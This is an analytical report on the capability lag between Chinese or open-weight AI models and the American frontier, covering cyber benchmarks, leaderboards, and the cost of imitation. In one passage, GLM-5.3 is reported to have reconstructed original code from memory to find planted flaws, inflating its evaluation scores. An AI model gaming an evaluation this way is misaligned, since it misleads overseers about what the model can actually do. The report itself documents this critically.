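AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had given lags of six to ten months, so it concludes that the gap has narrowed. It warns that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark takes the longer lag on the range as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on short tests and still generalize less well than proprietary ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells proprietary models, but AISI's results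 show the pattern he points to.

Two other estimates fall in the same range. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. According to The Decoder, open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months across 291 tasks. Lyptus also found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so on its numbers open models can handle tasks about half as long as closed models can. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi thought one could argue that GLM-5.2's core abilities lag by four to seven months, leaving aside the Mythos class of models and what he sees as GLM-5.2's inferior generalization.

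Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A week later, the two governments' institutes published a joint assessment. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and well below the best American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | not stated as one figure |
| ExploitBench, tasks with arbitrary code execution | not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
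| "The Last Ones", average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and awards points for each stage of turning it into an attack. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 earned points for the earlier stages but never achieved code execution. However, it finished the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. Four released American models had already done so, the best two in six and seven of ten runs.

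The institutes didn't convert these results into months, but CAISI's other results allow a rough conversion. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, below the 41 percent that CAISI had recorded for GPT-5.5, which came out twelve weeks earlier. But Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found level with Opus 4.6, a model from early February. These comparisons put the lag between just under three months and a little over five. The estimate is loose because the institutes could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 and calculated its overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone.

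The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated Kimi K3's lag in general capability. Using Epoch's method and the few results then available, scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Those two models' release dates imply a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, while straight lines fitted to each country's record-setting models give 6.1 months. The score has a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's May scores, the bottom of that interval is about GPT-5.2's level, released seven months before Kimi K3, and the top is about the level of GPT-5.5, released less than three months before. The same calculation on the Artificial Analysis index gives a lag of one to three months.

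### GLM-5.3 and the autumn of 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and most measurements since then have tested its hacking skills. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, with a score similar to that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Epoch says it built the index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build an attack from a known flaw.

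Tom's Hardware wrongly describes what appears to be this result as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch measured only cyber skills, and the six to seven months is the time between GLM-5.3 and the older closed models it equaled.

Anthropic's own tests suggest a somewhat shorter lag. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on its own from start to finish. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. If the two models are equally capable, the lag is four to five months. This comparison is stricter than the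 usual one with public releases, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

Whether Epoch and Anthropic disagree depends on the date from which the six to seven months are counted back. Counting from August gives January or February, well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while counting from mid-October, when Epoch published its result, gives about the time of the announcement.

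GLM-5.3 was much further from the current frontier on a harder test. The security company Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios, each with several interdependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Irregular saw GLM-5.3 as starting a progression that closed models had begun with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is about where GPT-5.2 was, the lag on this kind of task is eight months, but Help Net Security doesn't report that the two scored the same.

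Irregular also found a reason to distrust some cyber scores. When GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, it often reconstructed the original code from memory. This contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model can then find the flaw by comparing the two versions, without much skill at finding flaws. Closed models do this too, so it isn't clear whether it makes the measured lag too long or too short.

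There is little evidence from the autumn outside cyber. In September, Epoch AI published a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. According to its research page *Open-weight models*, the best score had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

### Is the lag shrinking?

| Published | Source | Compared with the American or closed frontier | Subject | Lag in months |
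|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | General | 3 on average |
| 2026 | Lyptus, via The Decoder | Open-weight models | Cyber | 5.7 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight models | General | 4 on average |
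| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| July 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | General | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6.1 from trend lines |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | 7 |
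| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The subjects and methods change from row to row in this table, so it shouldn't be read from top to bottom as a history. Only repeated measurements by the same evaluator are much use for judging a trend, and there are three pairs. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. CAISI's estimate of the general lag fell from eight months to six, but CAISI had changed its tests in between. Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag rose from three months to four, but Epoch had refit the index in between. AISI's pair is the best of the three, but it covers only cyber.

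Epoch's average of seven months includes the waits between Chinese releases, which the figures from CAISI and the UK institute mostly leave out. So their recent figures of four to six months don't prove that China has narrowed the gap by a month or more.

How fast could the lag plausibly be changing? Suppose that Chinese models now gain $c$ points a month, and that American models were gaining $u$ points a month when they passed the level where Chinese models are now. In one month, Chinese labs cover a stretch that took American labs $c/u$ months, while the calendar advances by one month. So

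$$\text{change in the lag per month} = 1 - \frac{c}{u}$$

The lag shrinks only if Chinese labs are gaining index points faster now than American labs did over the same range of scores. In July, scaling01 estimated that Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8. Compared with an American pace of 14.5 points, Z.ai's rate would shorten the lag by about 1.4 months a year, and Moonshot's would lengthen it by about half a month. Neither change would be detectable yet, because an error of two points in comparing two models shifts the estimate by about two months, and the lag changed by five months in the second half of 2025 just because no better Chinese model came out.

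We therefore can't tell from the data whether the lag is steady or slowly shrinking, but rapid change in either direction is unlikely. If Chinese labs had been closing the gap by, say, half a year every year, an average lag of seven months would have disappeared on every test by now, and it hasn't. If the lag had been growing that fast since 2024, it would be well over a year, and nobody has measured one that long since the days of GPT-4.

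American progress seems to have sped up since the spring. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on Epoch's index by November 11. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 159.4 in April. If scores from the two editions of the index are comparable, the frontier rose at about 27 points a year in between, nearly twice its earlier rate. A lag measured backward from Kimi K3 doesn't include this faster progress, because Kimi K3's estimated score of 155.5 is below the range where American models sped up. When Chinese models reach that range, $u$ will be much larger. If they are gaining 15 points a year, the lag would grow by more than five months a year.

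If Chinese models gain 15 points a year from their July 2026 score of 155.5, they will reach 174 in about October 2027, eleven months after Fable 5.2. Scaling01 made a similar projection for Mythos Preview, which has an estimated score of 161, and found that Chinese models would match it eight and a half to eleven months after its announcement. These forecasts assume that Chinese labs won't speed up as well, which is a strong assumption if they learn from the leaders' releases.

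### Where "up to nine months" comes from

A Tom's Hardware headline in late November 2026 said that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". That figure is not a measurement. The article starts from Mozilla's three to six months and adds the effects of tighter chip-rental rules and American defenses against distillation. As evidence that the rental rules already matter, it cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had allegedly delayed its releases. The article says the gap grows "to an estimated nine months" if the distillation defenses slow Chinese progress further, but it doesn't say who made the estimate or how.

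The nine-month figure is a conditional forecast that adds about three months to the top of someone else's range for open-weight models. A lag of that length would not be new, since CAISI's figure for V4 Pro was eight months and some of AISI's for 2025 were higher. The forecast may well come true, but the calculation from Epoch's scores gives a similar lag without any new restrictions on chips or distillation, because the American frontier has been moving faster. A nine-month lag measured in 2027 would therefore not by itself show that the restrictions caused it.

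## Why do some rankings show near parity, and what does a figure in months leave out?

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), says the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed." It came out in April, a few weeks before CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Stanford based the claim on one leaderboard, Arena. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 percent.

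### What 39 Arena points mean

An Arena user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then calculates the ratings that best fit thousands of these votes. Only the difference between two ratings matters. The scale works like CAISI's, so Claude's 39-point lead gives it odds of $10^{39/400} \approx 1.25$ to 1. Leaving ties aside, users would prefer Claude's answer about 56 times in 100.

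The 2.7 percent has no such meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the two models would have 503 and 464, and the gap would be 8.4 percent, but users would still prefer Claude 56 percent of the time. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) describes the 2.7 percent as a fall from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those earlier figures were differences in benchmark scores, not Arena ratings.

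Win rates do show that Chinese models have come a long way. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, the best American model had more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000, so users would have preferred the American model at least 85 percent of the time. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by only 5 points, which is a win rate of 50.7 percent. (Stanford also writes that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025. When the differences are this small, it's hard to say who was first.)

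Arena's ratings also allow a rough estimate of the lag. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point gap equals a lag of about five months. This assumes that ratings from the two dates are comparable and that progress was steady, but the estimate is well within the range that CAISI and Epoch AI found by other means. Stanford's data therefore hardly conflict with theirs, and the disagreement is mostly about whether a five-month lag counts as a closed gap.

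An overall win rate can also understate differences in ability. Suppose two models answer 80 percent of prompts equally well and split those votes evenly, but the better model wins four out of five votes on the other 20 percent, which are harder. Its overall win rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, the same as Claude's, but people who ask the harder questions would find one model far better.

Stanford warns that voters' preferences may not reflect which answers are correct. It also cites Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can swap variants of a model without the public record showing it, and that training on Arena-style conversations improves a model's performance on similar tests.

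### The 6 percent and the 3 percent

China Daily took its figure of around 3 percent from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. The figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks scored out of 100. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, which ABC Color's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE.UU. en IA* (2026) identifies as Claude Fable 5.1. The June figure of 6 percent presumably comes from LiveBench too, since both reports give 9 percent for May.

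A percentage of a LiveBench score means more than a percentage of an Arena rating, because LiveBench has a true zero. But the comparison still depends on whether one counts points earned or points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so one could equally report that DeepSeek's lost 14 percent more.

The ranking looks less like parity than the percentage does. V4.1 Flash was sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. China Daily also reports that some Qwen, GLM and Kimi models scored above DeepSeek on Artificial Analysis's tests, so the 3 percent depends on one model doing unusually well on one benchmark. Robert Lea, who wrote Bloomberg Intelligence's report, cautioned that such rankings shift.

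China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, as saying that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and that the gap then shrank to two or three months. Two or three months is at the low end of published estimates, and two to three years is much longer than 14 months, the widest gap Epoch AI has found since 2023, so he may be exaggerating how much China has caught up.

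### How Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world, with 57 points on its Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after K3's release, though the article added that newer American systems could restore some of the lead. By mid-September, K3 was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

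American labs had since released better models, and Artificial Analysis had revised its tests twice in quick succession. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models scored close to full marks, and added long office projects and harder coding tasks. It also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20 to 45 percent, to make the index harder to game.

Models that appear in both Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) and the September results show what the new tests did on their own:

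| Model | July index | September index | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 42 to 47 | −10 to −15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 42 | −13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 | −13 |

The range for Kimi K3 comes from its place in the September ranking, below Sol and no lower than GLM-5.3 Flash, which scored 42. Scores fell because the tests got harder, not because the models got worse, and the weaker models lost more points. The gap between American models widened too. Luna was 9 points behind Fable 5 in July and 12 behind in September. K3 went from 3 points behind Fable 5 to between 3 and 8 behind, so the new tests added at most 5 points to its deficit.

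The new American models widened the gap by about three points. In early August, before the main revisions, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 first with 63, three points above Fable 5's July score. In September, it had Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53, again three points above Fable 5. Together, the new models and the revisions left K3 between 6 and 11 points behind the leaders, or 11 to 21 percent, up from 5 percent in July.

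New releases, by contrast, account for most of the fall in rank. At least four of the eight models ahead of K3 in September had come out since July. K3 was still between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, or level with one of them.

(Artificial Analysis has since brought out version 5 of the index, on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has taken first place.)

In July, scaling01 fitted trends to Artificial Analysis's old index and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but the same method showed no crossover on Epoch's index. Scaling01 trusted Epoch's index more, because the old Artificial Analysis index gave 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems and didn't account for how hard each test was. In scaling01's view, the near parity on the old index was real, but it reflected everyday usefulness rather than general capability.

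### Easy tests, public tests and long tasks

A test can't show which of two models is better if both get nearly everything right. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 96.88 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.68. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were 1 percent apart on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 9 percent apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. By early 2026, the top 15 models were also close together on MMLU-Pro, within little more than four points of each other. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that Artificial Analysis had dropped both MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025 from its index in January.

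CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on GPQA Diamond. All the scores in both areas were 90 percent or higher. The results show that V4 Pro is good at these subjects, but scores that high leave little room for a gap to show.

Public tests have a different weakness. Their questions can end up in training data by accident, and developers can also train on similar tasks to raise their scores. American labs can do this too, so it narrows the measured gap only if Chinese labs do more of it or gain more from it. Scaling01 considers this one possible reason for Chinese labs' fast progress on the Artificial Analysis index. Scaling01 also noticed that the 35 benchmark results Moonshot published for K3 included no cyber tests and no serious mathematics. In Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished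 problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Long tasks widen the gap between models because errors accumulate. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time and another 98 percent. They are almost equal on a single step, but on a 100-step task that allows no mistakes, the first succeeds 37 percent of the time and the second 13 percent. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so the effect is usually weaker, but it is consistent with the UK institute's finding that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven on a simulated network. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, similarly told China Daily that Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

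Chinese models don't do badly on a test just because it is private or long. AA-Briefcase, which is both, gives models office projects that would take weeks, with thousands of files to read. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 came second on it with a rating of 1543, close behind Fable 5's 1574 and ahead of every other American model tested. On a private set of 657 business workflows, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 62.2 percent in September, against 68.5 for GPT-6 Astra. The large deficits are in particular subjects, such as building cyberattacks, very hard mathematics and porting software. A lab that concentrates on office work can come close to the frontier on it.

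### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these rankings leave out models that labs have not released to the public. RANE's *China Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) points out that the July comparisons excluded Anthropic's Mythos, which only selected organizations could use. The rankings also omit OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model, which the company says wrote the hundreds of manuscripts it published in October 2026.

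One might expect a withheld American model to lengthen the lag automatically, but by scaling01's estimate Mythos Preview is well above K3's level, so it doesn't affect K3's lag. What matters is when American labs first had models at K3's level, and for how long they kept those to themselves. The same goes for the Chinese lab:

$$\text{internal lag} = \text{public lag} + \text{American release delay} - \text{Chinese release delay}$$

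With a public lag of five months, an American delay of three and a Chinese delay of one, the internal lag is seven months.

Companies mostly keep the delays secret, though Mythos Preview is a partial exception. Anthropic's staff had access to it, or to an earlier version, from February 24, 2026, and the company announced it on April 7. Fable 5, the first public model with about the same estimated score on Epoch's index, followed on June 9. The date when Anthropic reached that level therefore varies by up to three and a half months, depending on which event one counts. GLM-5.3 nearly equaled Mythos Preview at building exploits, and its lag is six weeks longer when counted from the staff's access instead of the announcement.

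Scaling01 thinks American labs test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese labs do, which could add about a month. In July, scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back finished models because the legal position was unclear, and wrote that nobody would be talking about China catching up if the two had released GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. Seven weeks later both models were out and led the Artificial Analysis index, though it isn't known whether they were finished in July.

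Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows what those labs hold back. Startups that need investors and users have good reason to publish their best models quickly, so Chinese labs probably wait less time before release than American labs do. If so, the gap between the two countries' best internal models is longer than the gap between their public ones. But this is a guess based on incentives, and a single strong model that ByteDance or Alibaba kept private would change the answer.

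### Cost and reliability

A lag compares the best models regardless of price, so the order can differ for a buyer with a fixed budget. In September, GLM-5.3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, but GLM-5.3 Flash cost 25 cents a task and Terra cost $1.40. Artificial Analysis found no model that scored higher for 25 cents or less, so China was ahead at that price. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison shows DeepSeek's V4 Flash of July 31 scoring 50 on the older index for about 3 cents a task.

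Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that for 98 percent of customers a difference of 1 or 2 percent "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". That fairly describes the choice between DeepSeek's cheap models and the American flagships, but it fits Kimi K3, the model he was talking about, much less well. Artificial Analysis put K3 at 94 cents a task in July, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. On AA-Briefcase, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

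Reliability is harder to judge from a ranking. Artificial Analysis reports that K3's hallucination rate was 51 percent, up from 39 percent for Moonshot's previous model, K2.6. The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, out of all those it doesn't get right. K3 also got 46 percent of all questions right, up from 33 percent. Together, these figures imply that K3 gave wrong answers to about 28 percent of all questions and K2.6 to 26 percent. When K3 did answer, it was right about 63 percent of the time, up from 56 percent for K2.6, but it was less likely to admit that it didn't know when it failed to get a question right.

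The date of a first success can also hide unreliability. Kimi K3 can now complete the UK institute's network attack, as the best American models can, but it succeeded in only one of ten runs, far less often than they do. Even the leaders are less dependable than their average scores suggest. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 percent on the business workflows, but that includes partial credit, and it completed only 41.6 percent of them in full without breaking a rule.

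### How much can change in six months?

Scaling01 writes that the length of software tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people, has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the leading model can complete tasks $2^{6/4} \approx 2.8$ times as long as a model six months behind can. If the leader can complete tasks that take a programmer 16 hours, the follower can complete tasks that take a little under six. If the length doubled every eight months instead, the follower could complete tasks that take about nine and a half hours.

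Epoch's index shows a similar pattern. It usually rises by about 14.5 points a year, so a six-month gap is worth about 7 points. At the pace of April to November 2026, the same gap is worth 13.5 points, if the editions of the index are comparable. If a Chinese model six months behind scores 50 percent on ARC-AGI, the abstract-reasoning benchmark, Epoch's formula predicts that the best American model would score about 82 percent at the usual pace and about 94 percent at the recent one.

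## Why should copying a breakthrough be easier than inventing one?

Hassabis didn't explain how he arrived at his claim that inventing something is about 100 times harder than copying it. But there is a sound economic argument that copying should be easier, and one can put rough numbers on its parts. An inventor pays for failed attempts, starts without knowing whether the goal is reachable, and has to work with the tools and chips available at the time. Anyone who follows later faces less of each problem.

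### An example with twenty experiments

Suppose a lab has twenty ideas for making its models reason better. It tests them all at once, at $10 million each, and one works. The lab then spends $50 million on the final training run, which produces the model it releases, bringing its total to $250 million. A second lab that finds out which idea worked can repeat only that experiment and do a final run of the same size, spending $60 million in total.

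The second lab saves 95 percent of the cost of the experiments, but its whole project still costs about a quarter as much as the original because both labs must pay for a final training run. How much a follower can save therefore depends on how a lab splits its budget between experiments and final training.

A follower can save money without knowing the exact recipe. If it knows only that one of the twenty ideas works, it can test them one after another and stop at the first success, which takes 10.5 tries on average. If a published hint rules out fifteen, the follower needs only three on average.

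The inventor didn't even know that any of the twenty would work. Suppose only one in four such research programs succeeds. For every success, inventors as a group then spend $800 million on experiments and $50 million on the final run, a total of 14 times what the follower pays. For the ratio to reach 100, only about one program in thirty could succeed. That isn't absurd for an idea as important as the transformer. But the 100 would measure how often research fails across the field, and the lab that succeeded would have spent only about four times as much as the follower.

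### How much of a lab's budget goes into experiments?

Epoch AI has estimated how much of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models. Press reports put the company's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, bringing the total to $5 billion. For the final run of GPT-4.5, the largest of the released models, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of a little over $400 million.

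Final training runs together made up 9.6 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). OpenAI spent the rest on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models it never released.

A rival that could skip all of that would pay about a tenth of what OpenAI paid. That is an upper limit on the saving, because a follower would still need some of those things, such as the synthetic data, and because part of the money went toward later models. The estimate is also rough, because the underlying documents, which OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, included a forecast for the last quarter of the year.

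If Chinese labs could skip most experiments, final training runs should take up a much larger share of their budgets. Denain and Wu could check this for Z.ai and for MiniMax, another Chinese startup, because both disclosed their compute spending before going public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final training |
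|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion (2024) | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million (July 2024 to June 2025) | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million (October 2024 to September 2025) | 22.6% | $4.40 |

MiniMax looks like a follower that saves on experiments, but Z.ai hardly does. MiniMax's figure also depends on an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models. Without those models, the share of its R&D compute spent on final runs falls to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu consider three data points too few to settle the question. Still, both companies spent more than three-quarters of their R&D compute on something other than final runs, so neither was simply repeating an experiment that had worked for someone else.

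### Falling costs help leaders as well as followers

A follower also gains just by starting later, because training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two reasons. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, has also risen. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy on ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs, halved every nine months. Together, these rates divide the cost by about 3.6 each year.

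Actual prices fell at a similar pace. Training a program to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues write the relation between money and performance as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

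A developer's investment buys computing operations on the available hardware, and the available algorithms turn those operations into performance. Over time, a dollar buys more operations, and the same number of operations yields more performance. A given level of performance therefore costs less, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and this benefits the biggest spenders too.

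For example, suppose costs fall by three-quarters every year, and a new capability would cost $400 million today. A lab that spends $100 million on each model gets the capability in one year, a company that spends $25 million gets it in two, and a startup that spends $6.25 million gets it in three. By then, the biggest lab's $100 million buys a model that would cost $6.4 billion today. The startup has matched what the biggest lab could do two years earlier, but it hasn't narrowed the gap between them.

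If budgets stay constant and everyone has the same methods, the lag stays constant as well:

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

Here $R$ is the leader's budget divided by the follower's, and $g$ is the factor by which costs fall each year. OpenAI's R&D compute budget was 23 times Z.ai's. With costs falling 3.6-fold a year, that implies a lag of about two and a half years, but CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only about six months behind.

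The two and a half years is only a rough estimate, because Z.ai's figure leaves out chips it owns, the company has raised money since, and part of the rate comes from image recognition. But the discrepancy is so large that cheaper computation alone probably doesn't explain how Chinese labs stay close. They must also be learning a good deal from the leaders, whether through published ideas, distillation or just seeing what works.

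Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions, and most of the changes favor the leaders. The biggest developers have raised their spending faster than everyone else, which increases $R$, and they are still doing so. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Leaders also keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. When a company keeps an algorithmic improvement secret, only its own compute becomes more effective until a rival rediscovers the improvement, hears about it or hires someone who knows it.

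A performance ceiling, by contrast, helps followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then extra spending has barely improved the leaders' results, while followers have been able to close the gap. Routine customer service could reach a similar ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Catching up there would not mean that Chinese labs had caught up in tasks where better models still help.

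### Is the ratio really 100 to 1?

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) examined the cost of imitating 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Other firms had already imitated 34 of them, so those costs were known. The innovating firms estimated the costs for the other 14.

Mansfield later summarized the results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. But for half of the products, the cost ratio was either below 40 percent or above 90 percent. For about one in seven, imitating cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how that patents don't disclose, gained from long experience with related products.

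AI differs from those industries in ways that could make copying cheaper. Mansfield's costs included factories, equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing, which imitators have to pay for too. A lab that copies an AI model also needs computers, but it can rent them, and the cost of reaching the same performance falls much faster than the cost of building a chemical plant. The study's figures for innovators covered products they had brought to market, so those figures presumably left out most of the failed research. And an AI company can't sell access to a model without letting rivals see what the model can do. The drug industry is similar in this respect, because without patents an imitator could often work out a new drug's composition quickly and cheaply.

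A pill can be analyzed in a laboratory, but someone who uses a closed model can't see its parameters or how it was trained. AI labs rely much more on secrecy than on patents, and secrecy can be the better protection. For two of the unpatented products in Mansfield's sample, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the innovator would have had to disclose secret information.

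The figures for compute give an idea of how far the ratio could rise:

| Comparison | Inventor's cost divided by follower's |
|---|---|
| Average in Mansfield's sample | 1.5 |
| OpenAI and Z.ai, per dollar of final training | 1.3 |
| OpenAI and MiniMax, per dollar of final training | 2.4 |
| OpenAI and a follower that skips everything but the final run | 10 |
| The same follower, six months later | 20 |
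| The same follower, 21 months later | 100 |

The last two rows assume that costs fall 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a follower could make a model for a hundredth of the inventor's cost only if it came nearly two years later and needed no experiments. Chinese labs are closer than that, and the two that have disclosed their spending, Z.ai and MiniMax, do run experiments. Applying six months of falling costs to their figures puts the ratio between two and five. This crude estimate is based on only two companies and covers compute, not salaries or data.

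Hassabis may have meant something other than cost. If he was counting all the failed research programs behind each breakthrough, a ratio of 100 to 1 is possible, though nobody has measured it. But the inventor of a particular model almost certainly spends less than 100 times as much as its imitators.

### Copying takes skill

The example of the twenty experiments assumed that the second lab could repeat the successful one as soon as it heard about it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that this is often false. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use, and it depends mostly on what the firm already knows. They cite a study in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, Lisp, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they already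 understood the concepts.

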